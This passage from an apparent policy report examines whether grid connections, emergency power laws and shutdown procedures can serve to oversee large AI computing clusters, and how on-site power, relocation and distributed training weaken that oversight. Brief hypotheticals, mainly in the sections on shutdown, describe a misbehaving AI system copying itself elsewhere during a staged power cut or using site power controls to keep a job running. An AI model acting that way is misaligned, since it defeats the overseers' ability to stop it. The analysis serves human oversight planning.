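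| Paid reduction | Volunteers with at least 75 MW of demand | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |

The second method is the closest thing in American law to an off switch for clusters. Before a covered customer connects, its utility must have a protocol for curtailing it and any equipment the protocol needs. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* reads the requirement as covering all non-critical loads that connect at transmission voltage after the date in the law. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. The equipment would work just as well in an AI emergency, but the law provides for its use only during firm load shed.

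The rule on backup generators could exclude many of the largest AI sites, which increasingly lack full backup. Owners must report these generators to their utility, which must report them to ERCOT. But the rule covers generators only if they cannot export power to the grid and can together carry at least 50% of the site's demand. A 1,200 MW site with 500 MW of generators, or 42% of its demand, would fall outside the rule. It would still be subject to firm load shed if it connected after 2025. Stargate Abilene's first buildings opened earlier, so they are probably not subject to firm load shed.

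The law also doesn't override pollution rules, so a site whose air permit doesn't allow it to run its generators has to cut its load instead.

### The Texas rules in late 2026

Two of the main implementing rules are finished. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2026) adopted one in the spring for large customers that move in beside an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or set conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved under the law. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that in July the commission allowed an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its power use quickly in grid emergencies.

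The general connection standards followed on September 18. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to start drawing power. The commission could not drop the provisions on backup generators, because the law requires the standards to include the disclosure duty and ERCOT's power to call on the generators.

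The firm load shed duty is less settled. In October 2025, a commission attorney said that staff had yet to determine whether the duty needed its own rule (Van Winkle, 2025, *Texas Senate Bill 6*). This matters because the law doesn't specify how fast or how far a cluster's load must fall. Staff were also still collecting comments on the paid service.

Governor Greg Abbott acted much faster than the rule-makers, halting approvals of data center connections on August 3, 2026, until the state had audited the projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The queue stood at 474 GW, and ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The halt applied to new connections and did not cut power to clusters already running.

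### The federal orders of January 2026

Federal officials have used emergency powers on data centers once, during Winter Storm Fern. On January 22, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to be ready to use data centers' backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026). The department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

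The orders that followed were issued under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. ERCOT applied for one and received it on January 24, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM and Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, received theirs two days later, and all three orders had expired by the end of the month. The orders allowed the operators to direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid alert, which means that firm load shed is imminent or under way.

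The orders applied to customers' own equipment as well as to the utility. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-07* (2026) directed Duke Energy and the backup generation resources themselves to comply. But the Texas order exempted generators that serve critical needs, including defense, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). Utility Dive reported that PJM was working with the department to find data centers that had volunteered.

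The main criticism of the orders was about diesel exhaust. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, wrote that the approach put reliability ahead of air pollution rules and could expose nearby communities to dangerous emissions. The orders are a weak precedent for AI oversight because a cluster that obeyed them would have kept computing.

### Do federal emergency powers reach an AI emergency?

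Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" will best meet the emergency. It applies in wartime, or when an emergency arises from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or of the means to produce it, or "other causes".

The better reading is that the emergency power covers only problems with the supply of electricity. A government lawyer could argue that "other causes" is open-ended and that a power to direct delivery includes a power to stop it. But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things like those already named, and everything else in this list concerns electricity supply. The department's own regulations define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". The January orders, such as the Department of Energy's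 *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026), mentioned other causes only after a surge in demand and shortages. In a real shortage, the secretary might be able to send power elsewhere and leave a cluster with less, but that justification would end with the shortage.

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer to authorizing a cutoff. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The term covers a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or an imminent danger of one. The secretary can then order any owner, operator or user of that infrastructure to take the measures needed to protect or restore reliability. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president makes a new written finding.

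If someone used a model running in a cluster to break into power plants' controls, section 215A would probably apply, because the cluster is arguably a user of critical infrastructure and cutting its power could be a necessary measure. If the model did the same thing without anyone's instruction, lawyers would have to argue over whether software can commit a "malicious act", the law's term for a cyberattack. An AI system that attacked hospitals, helped design a weapon or copied itself to other computers would fall outside section 215A unless it also threatened the grid.

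Two other federal laws might reach further, though neither is about electricity:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block foreigners' property and transactions to deal with a foreign threat. The Commerce Department relied on it in January 2024 when it proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report some of their large training runs. It could probably stop a foreign customer from using a cluster, but it is a poor fit for an American company's own model.
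- Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. In the 2010 debate over an "internet kill switch", some cybersecurity specialists argued that it already covered parts of the internet. It would cut a cluster's data lines and leave its power on.

Local building officials can often have a utility cut power to a building that poses an immediate danger to life or property. Cities gave them that authority to deal with hazards such as unsafe wiring, and a court would probably be skeptical of an inspector who used it against an AI model.

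### What happens after the breaker opens

Once the backup generators have taken over, how long a site can run depends on its fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours' supply on site, and many owners keep one to three days' worth. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, and a road tanker holds about 9,000 gallons:

| Load on generators (MW) | Fuel per hour (gallons) | Fuel per day (gallons) | Tankers per day |
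|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,000 | 168,000 | 19 |
| 500 | 35,000 | 840,000 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 70,000 | 1,680,000 | 187 |

A gigawatt site running entirely on diesel would need a tanker every eight minutes. Police could stop the trucks, so a total power cut would succeed, but only after the site's fuel tanks ran dry. Gas turbines supplied by a pipeline don't depend on truck deliveries.

If grid power were cut, a site whose generators can carry only 40% of its load would lose the rest as soon as its batteries ran down. This might not stop a particular job, because whoever controls the site's power, or an AI system with access to the controls, could choose to keep that job running. At a one-gigawatt site, the remaining 40% could still power about 240,000 current chips.

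Shutting everything down at once requires people on site. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button that disconnects the grid supply and the batteries together, mainly to protect firefighters. Some owners avoid installing one because an accidental press cuts power to the whole room. A large campus has many rooms, and officials would need to know in advance where the controls are and who can operate them.

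Asking the company to halt a job is faster than cutting the power. The operator can stop the job with a software command in seconds, so cutting the power makes sense only if the operator refuses or has lost control of the system.

### Taking a gigawatt off in stages

Abruptly cutting a gigawatt of load would also disturb the grid, but an emergency cut to one cluster would probably be safe. Frequency would barely change in the East, and even in Texas the loss would be well within ERCOT's 3,200 MW limit. However, voltage near the site could rise enough to trip neighboring sites, and cutting three or four large sites together might not be safe.

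Grid operators would therefore want to cut the power gradually. At the Southwest Power Pool's normal limit of 20 MW per minute, cutting a gigawatt would take 50 minutes. In an emergency they could go faster, for instance by dropping four blocks of 250 MW five minutes apart, which would take 15 minutes. That pace looks feasible because PJM rebalanced its system within nine minutes after a much larger loss in July, but engineers would have to study each site beforehand.

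A staged cut carries risks that don't arise in an ordinary shortage. Fifteen minutes is long enough for the operator to save its work, possibly including the model officials want to stop, or for a misbehaving system to copy itself elsewhere. Officials could guard against the copying by disconnecting the site's data lines first, which has little immediate effect on the grid.

### Who else loses service

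On October 20, 2025, a software fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted banks, government websites and many other services, some as far away as Britain. The outage shows how many people can depend on one group of data centers. Hospitals and payment systems often have copies of their software elsewhere. In a power cut, many of those copies would work as planned, but some would not.

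Cutting power to a site built for one developer's training runs is much safer than cutting power to one that runs models for users, because few outsiders need a training site from minute to minute. If a hospital's staff use an AI model to draft notes or read scans, stopping the model interrupts their work, even if the hospital keeps its own records elsewhere. Separate feeds to each building would limit the disruption. At Stargate Abilene, where Epoch AI puts the buildings at about 147 MW each, a utility able to switch them individually could stop one and leave the others running.

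Officials would also need to know whom to call. Van Winkle listed the difference between a data center's owner and its tenant among the difficulties Texas regulators had already faced. The utility's contact usually works for the building's operator, which may have no access to the tenant's models.

### A procedure agreed in advance

Without a plan, officials facing a dangerous AI system would have to stretch a law written for storms and blackouts while lawyers argued about it. They might act too late, or cut off the wrong building. Congress or a state legislature could set out a procedure beforehand, perhaps along these lines:

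1. A technical agency finds, on evidence it puts in writing, that a particular system is causing or about to cause grave harm.
2. The agency orders the operator to stop the job and isolate it from the network within a fixed time.
3. If the operator cannot or will not comply, one named official may order a power cut, with the consent of a second agency.
4. The grid operator decides how fast to reduce the load, while staff or police on site deal with the generators.
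5. The order lapses after 72 hours unless a judge extends it.
6. An independent body publishes a review, and the government compensates anyone it cut off by mistake.

Some safeguards already exist. Section 215A requires a written finding and sets an expiry date, and the January orders exempted critical users. But sections 202(c) and 215A both let the secretary act without notice or a hearing. That is reasonable in a storm, when the order affects everyone in the same position and the facts are easy to check, but much riskier when the order targets one company based on a disputed judgment about its software.

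Mistakes could outnumber real emergencies. Suppose there are 50 large clusters, each with a 1% chance per year of triggering a false alarm, and one true emergency every 20 years. Officials would make ten mistaken cuts for every justified one. These rates are invented, but the problem applies to any rare event. A 1 GW site that costs $40 billion, written off over five years, loses about $22 million for each day without power, so ten mistaken cuts of a day each would cost about $220 million. That is a small price for preventing a catastrophe, provided that the sites host little besides AI work. If each mistake also interrupted hospitals and payments, people would soon stop tolerating the procedure.

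The risk of misuse is harder to estimate. Governments in many countries have shut down the internet during protests and elections, usually citing public safety. An administration that could turn off an AI company's clusters would have strong leverage over the company even if it never gave the order. Requiring a second agency's consent and a judge's approval within days would limit misuse, but a 72-hour outage just before an election could cause harm before any court ruled. Someone could also forge an order, so control rooms would need to confirm each one with a second person through a separate channel.

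There is still a good case for a narrow procedure that starts with the operator and cuts power only as a last resort. Much of the preparation is useful even if nobody ever invokes the procedure, including a current list of contacts, a map of each site's feeds and generators, and a record of which buildings serve critical users. A drill would show whether the rest is realistic. A utility and an owner could disconnect one building from the grid, shut down its generators, and time how long the chips keep running.

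## How far do on-site power, relocation and smaller sites weaken grid-based oversight?

On-site power weakens grid-based oversight more than relocation or smaller sites do. Three of the five largest AI sites have their own gas plants or are building them, and a cluster that never connects to the grid avoids nearly every rule that FERC, NERC and the grid operators have written. Spreading a cluster over smaller sites gets around size thresholds but requires permits in more places. A developer that moves abroad needs permission from a foreign government instead of an American utility, and often needs an American export license too. Officials could still find most of these clusters, but they would have less control over them.

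### Electricity compared with chips

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties that make an input governable. They don't rate electricity, so the electricity ratings below are a judgment.

| Property | Advanced AI chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | High for a large site, low for what the site computes |
| Excludability | High | Medium, because a refused customer can generate its own |
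| Quantifiability | High | High for megawatts, medium for computing capacity |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low |

Many researchers consider chips the stronger chokepoint, mainly because of the last row. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces. Those machines took decades to develop, so an AI developer cut off from this supply chain can't quickly find another. Electricity, by contrast, comes from thousands of power plants, and a developer can build its own.

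Developers have found ways around a shortage of gas turbines that once looked like a bottleneck. According to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 report from the data firm Cleanview, three manufacturers control about 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient turbines, and some buyers must wait until the early 2030s. Developers instead bought trailer-mounted generators, fuel cells, engines of the kind used in cruise ships, and refurbished Boeing 747 engines. Crusoe, which is building Stargate Abilene, ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) concludes that getting around the turbine shortage proved "far easier than many had feared". Older chips are a much poorer substitute for current chips than this equipment is for large turbines.

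A grid connection still has some advantages over chips as a point of control. A substation stays in place and serves the cluster for as long as it runs, whereas a chip can change hands after its sale. Developers often request power years before their chips arrive. A state government can also act on a connection by itself, while control over chip production depends on cooperation with Taiwan and the Netherlands. Finally, a developer that gets chips from outside the dominant supply chain still needs electricity. China's Z.ai has reportedly obtained such chips for a 1 GW site, although only the Chinese government could withhold power there.

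### How much capacity plans to generate its own power

In June 2026, Thomas counted 59 US data centers that planned about 90 GW of their own generation, more than 25% of all planned data center capacity in the country. About 2 GW of this generation was operating. Another 1.2% of the 90 GW was under construction, 36% had permits, and 60% had only been announced or was in early planning.

An earlier edition, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, put the share higher, at roughly 30%, with 46 sites and 56 GW. Together, the two editions imply that total planned capacity rose from about 190 GW to as much as 360 GW, an increase that reflects how easily developers announce projects more than how many they will build. An independent count supports this. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported 2 GW of on-site gas power operating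 at data centers worldwide and 114 GW planned, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States.

Building has since sped up. By October, announced capacity had passed 100 GW, operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, according to Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* (2026). In June, Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of the year, so the buildout appears ahead of forecast, though Cleanview changed its tracking method between June and October. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Cleanview and Eliahou Ontiveros's firm both sell data on this market, so they have some reason to stress its growth.

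### xAI's turbines near Memphis

The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, showed how quickly a developer can bypass the grid. Works in Progress reports that xAI's first Memphis data center could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, and that the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. The first chips were running about four months after site work began. By mid-2026, the company's two Colossus sites had 1,498 MW of operating turbines, about three-quarters of all the on-site capacity Thomas found in operation.

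xAI gained part of that speed by running turbines without air permits. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) describes the dispute over the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies Colossus 2 across the state line in Tennessee. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. According to its complaint, the plant has at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, which could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

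On October 30, a federal judge ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the case proceed. By then, the turbines named in the complaint had been in place for at least ten months. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if each turbine counted as one violation. Thomas estimates that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year, so 495 MW could earn at least $13.6 million a day. A developer could rationally accept such a fine in order to start early. A court order to stop the turbines or fit pollution controls would be harder to ignore.

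### Waiting times, costs and remaining permits

Most on-site equipment reaches a site sooner than a grid connection in a crowded area, according to Thomas:

| Source of power | Time or limit on supply |
|---|---|
| Grid connection in northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| Largest gas turbines | Delivery as late as the early 2030s, then 1 to 2 years to install |
| Trailer-mounted turbine | 14 days to install, according to its manufacturer |
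| Boom Supersonic's turbines | First deliveries expected in 2027 |
| Bloom Energy's fuel cells | 1 GW a year, with 2 GW planned by the end of 2026 |

IFP points out that an off-grid developer has to pay for spare generators and a private network that a connected site wouldn't need. Works in Progress adds that grid power is cheaper on average and more reliable. These costs are small beside the value of starting early. At the $3,467 per kilowatt of the gas plant recently announced in Pennsylvania, 1 GW of generation costs about $3.5 billion, or 9% of a $40 billion site. Thomas's lower estimate of revenue, $10 billion a year for 1 GW, would cover that in about four months. This comparison uses revenue rather than profit and leaves out fuel, but at an illustrative $40 per megawatt-hour, a full year of gas would add only $350 million.

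Permits and pipelines are a bigger obstacle to on-site power than money. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, an OpenAI and Oracle site with a planned 2.45 GW power plant, so the project will probably miss its 2027 opening. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius struggled to get an air permit for 400 MW of gas engines at a data center it is building for Microsoft. Thomas estimates that 13 GW of on-site power could be running by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, but only 5 GW if delays like these are common.

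State and local governments therefore keep some power over off-grid clusters. Five states, led by Texas, account for 83% of the planned on-site capacity, so a few legislatures could set terms for most of it. However, developers chose those states partly for their light regulation. Regulators also can't use air permits to judge an AI model, just as they can't use grid rules, because the legal purpose of the permits is clean air. Cleaner equipment may reduce the public record, since plants with lower emissions can often qualify for simpler permits. Project Jupiter, for example, switched from turbines to fuel cells, which emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide.

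At many sites, on-site power delays grid oversight but doesn't end it. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run on its own 366 MW gas plant for five years, after which it may join the local utility's network. Other sites, including multi-gigawatt campuses planned in Utah and West Virginia, are meant to stay off the grid entirely. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that plants built as a stopgap may, for economic reasons, keep running long after a grid connection becomes available. Even a delay of a year or two matters, since a gigawatt cluster can finish a large training run in weeks. At Stargate Abilene, on-site turbines let training begin before the full grid connection is complete.

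Thresholds are harder to apply to a site that has a small grid connection and a large power plant of its own. A site that draws 8 MW from the grid and generates 422 MW itself might fall below NERC's proposed 50 MW threshold, depending on whether NERC counts the site's entire computing load or only the power supplied by the grid.

### Laws that would free off-grid suppliers

Several state legislatures want to make it easier to go off-grid. Ohio's 2025 House Bill 15 gives on-site power plants a 45-day approval process with no public notice or hearing. A 2025 New Mexico law lets operators of private power networks bypass the state's renewable energy requirements. A Colorado bill would exempt off-grid suppliers of new business customers from utility regulation unless they chose to connect to the grid, according to Rush (2026), a resident who wrote to legislators supporting it.

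Senator Tom Cotton introduced the DATA Act in January 2026, and Representative Nick Begich followed with a House version, as Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026) reports. Troutman Energy Report's *senate proposes bill to exempt isolated large loads from federal regulation* (2026) explains that the bill creates a category of supplier called the consumer-regulated electric utility, which must serve new loads, operate independently of public utilities and stay disconnected from the bulk power system. The U.S. Senate's *DATA Act* exempts these suppliers from registering with NERC or following reliability standards unless they choose to connect to that system.

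Cotton argues that companies could then build their own power systems without affecting the existing grid. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter in Support of Removing Federal Barriers to Off-Grid Power* similarly argues that the law should not treat an isolated system like a public utility. The argument is sound as far as grid reliability goes. An isolated cluster can't trip neighboring facilities or make the region's generators oscillate, and its isolation already puts it largely outside NERC's authority.

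According to the coalition letter, the bill would also remove some federal reporting requirements, so the government would know less about who was generating power and how much. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* notes that state and local siting and permitting rules would remain. Utility Dive quotes an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists who expects utilities to oppose the bill because it threatens their growing revenue. Like the moratorium bills, the bill will expire with the current Congress.

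### One training run on several sites

Training no longer requires all the chips to be in one place, contrary to what Thomas writes. Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin with a dedicated fiber network so they can work on the same job.

The usual method gives each site a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training data. The sites then only have to exchange their gradients. For two sites, the traffic each one must send is

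bandwidth = number of parameters × bits per gradient ÷ time per step

Training a model with a trillion parameters, 16-bit gradients and a step every 2.5 seconds across two sites means sending 6.4 terabits of gradients per second in each direction. That is far more than an ordinary business connection can carry, but one modern pair of long-distance optical fibers can carry more than 20 terabits per second. Distance matters less than bandwidth, because light crosses 1,000 km of fiber in about 5 milliseconds. A company that owns or leases the fiber can link two sites with little loss of efficiency, especially if it sends some gradients while the chips are still computing.

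Sites can also communicate less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) showed that eight groups of chips could train separately for 500 steps before combining their results and still match the quality of ordinary synchronized training. In the example, that would cut average traffic to about 13 gigabits per second, which a commercial link can handle. The models tested had at most 400 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest today. In 2024, Prime Intellect used a related method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. Relying on such methods would still be risky for a frontier developer, because even a small loss of quality is expensive on a very large run.

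This creates a gap in rules based on the size of a single site. Ten sites of 45 MW each would fall below both NERC's proposed threshold and Texas's 75 MW threshold. At 1.66 kW per chip, they could together run about 271,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Even if coordination wasted a fifth of their computing, they could carry out 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in a little over five days.

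Nobody would split a cluster across ten sites just to save money, because the developer would need ten substations, ten sets of permits and the approval of ten communities. Voters rejected data centers in nearly all of November's local ballots. Each site would also be large enough for satellites to detect. Officials could close much of the oversight gap by counting all the sites that one company owns or rents as a single cluster, but they don't get the information they need for this under today's grid rules, since a utility doesn't see a site's tenants or its data links to other sites.

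### Moving abroad

IFP considers relocation abroad a worse option for the United States, which would lose the investment and the security benefits of hosting AI research. Its appeal to a developer depends on how quickly another country can supply power and what that country asks in return.

The Gulf states offer cheap energy and governments that can approve land, power and construction together. Abu Dhabi announced a 5 GW AI campus with American partners in May 2025. But the United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If those chips need about as much power as GB200s, each company's allotment would use roughly 58 MW. Filling the Abu Dhabi campus would take about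 86 such allotments.

A move to the Gulf could therefore put a cluster under stricter US conditions than it would face at home. Export licenses exist to protect national security, so officials can ask about customers and model theft, while a grid regulator in Ohio cannot. But a license gives the US government the most leverage before the chips ship, and afterward only the host government can cut their power.

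China produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its planners steer large data centers toward inland provinces with surplus power. American developers are unlikely to relocate there, because US rules have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. China matters more as a competitor that American grid rules don't affect.

Developers that moved to Europe or Singapore would mostly face a different set of conditions. Ireland and Singapore have strict criteria for new data centers, and BloombergNEF reports that Spain ranks applications for grid capacity by sustainability, while German grid operators favor projects that are technically ready. Some emerging markets connect data centers relatively quickly but rely heavily on coal. Developers with climate commitments might avoid those markets, though the rush to gas in the United States suggests that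 developers usually choose speed over such commitments.

### Why a megawatt threshold ages

The power needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, for two reasons. Newer chips do more computing per watt. After overheads, a GB200 does about 2.1 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as an H100, the generation before it. Better training methods also reach the same result with fewer operations. If chips improve by a factor h each year and methods by a factor a, then

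power needed after t years = power needed now ÷ (h × a)ᵗ

This assumes that the run takes the same time. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so h is 1.4. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Applied to a training run that needs 100 MW today, these rates give:

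| Computing needed halves every | After 1 year (MW) | After 2 years (MW) | After 3 years (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 39 | 16 | 6 |
| 8 months | 25 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 5 months | 14 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Even at the slowest rate, the run drops below a 50 MW threshold within a year. The estimates are based on past data and may not hold for every ability, and some improvements help only large runs. But the trend is clear enough that a threshold written for today's dangerous models would soon miss equally capable ones.

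The largest clusters keep growing because developers use efficiency gains to build better models as well as cheaper ones. A fixed threshold of 50 MW will therefore continue to cover frontier sites, which suits a rule about the most advanced models of the day but not one about a particular dangerous ability. Lowering the threshold every year wouldn't help for long, since an ordinary data center uses 10 to 25 MW and officials would soon be regulating most of the industry.

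Running a model takes far less power than training it. A rack of 72 GB200 chips, with its share of cooling, needs about 120 kW, roughly the peak demand of 30 American homes, and can run a copy of many large models. Once a model's files leak or its developer publishes them, grid rules have almost no effect on who uses it.

### Would strict rules drive the largest clusters away?

The central objection to grid-based oversight is that the strictest rules would affect only the developers willing to stay on the grid. Those with the most to hide, or the most money, would build their own power plants, and officials would lose their influence over them. Texas may be an early example. Thomas suggests that Senate Bill 6, which lets ERCOT cut off large customers in a shortage, may have encouraged on-site generation there. The evidence is thin, because the state's abundant gas and a connection queue that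 nearly quadrupled in the year the law passed could also explain it.

Developers have moved to on-site power more because of connection delays than because of regulation. Of the capacity Thomas counted in June, 92% dates from 2025 or later, and most of it came before FERC, NERC or ERCOT had finished their new rules. Developers' need for speed partly answers the objection, because a low-cost condition that came with a faster connection, such as IFP's bargain on security, would give them a reason to stay on the grid. But it also suggests that officials can add little delay without driving developers away. By the revenue estimate above, a four-month wait costs a 1 GW developer about as much as building a gas plant.

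Data centers that leave the grid are easy to see, as defenders of grid rules argue. Cleanview tracks more than 100 on-site gas plants through air permits and satellite images. Its images from August show one of the largest, at a Novva data center in West Jordan, Utah, which had started running with almost no press coverage. Defenders also argue that leaving the grid is slow and costly, but these claims are weaker. On-site power is often quicker than the grid, and its cost is modest for a company earning billions from the chips that run on it.

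Off-grid clusters can also be interrupted through their fuel supply. A gigawatt of gas generation needs a pipeline, and few sites could store enough fuel to run for long without it. Whoever controls the pipeline could stop the plant, though pipeline regulators have no clearer legal authority over AI than FERC's electricity staff do.

A legislature could avoid much of the problem by regulating the data center itself, whatever supplies its power. The moratorium bills in Congress do this with a 20 MW test that is based on the equipment in the building and would apply to an off-grid site. An AI disclosure or security law could use the same kind of definition and count linked sites together. Utilities and grid operators couldn't enforce such a law at a site that never connects to the grid, so the law would need an agency with its own inspectors.
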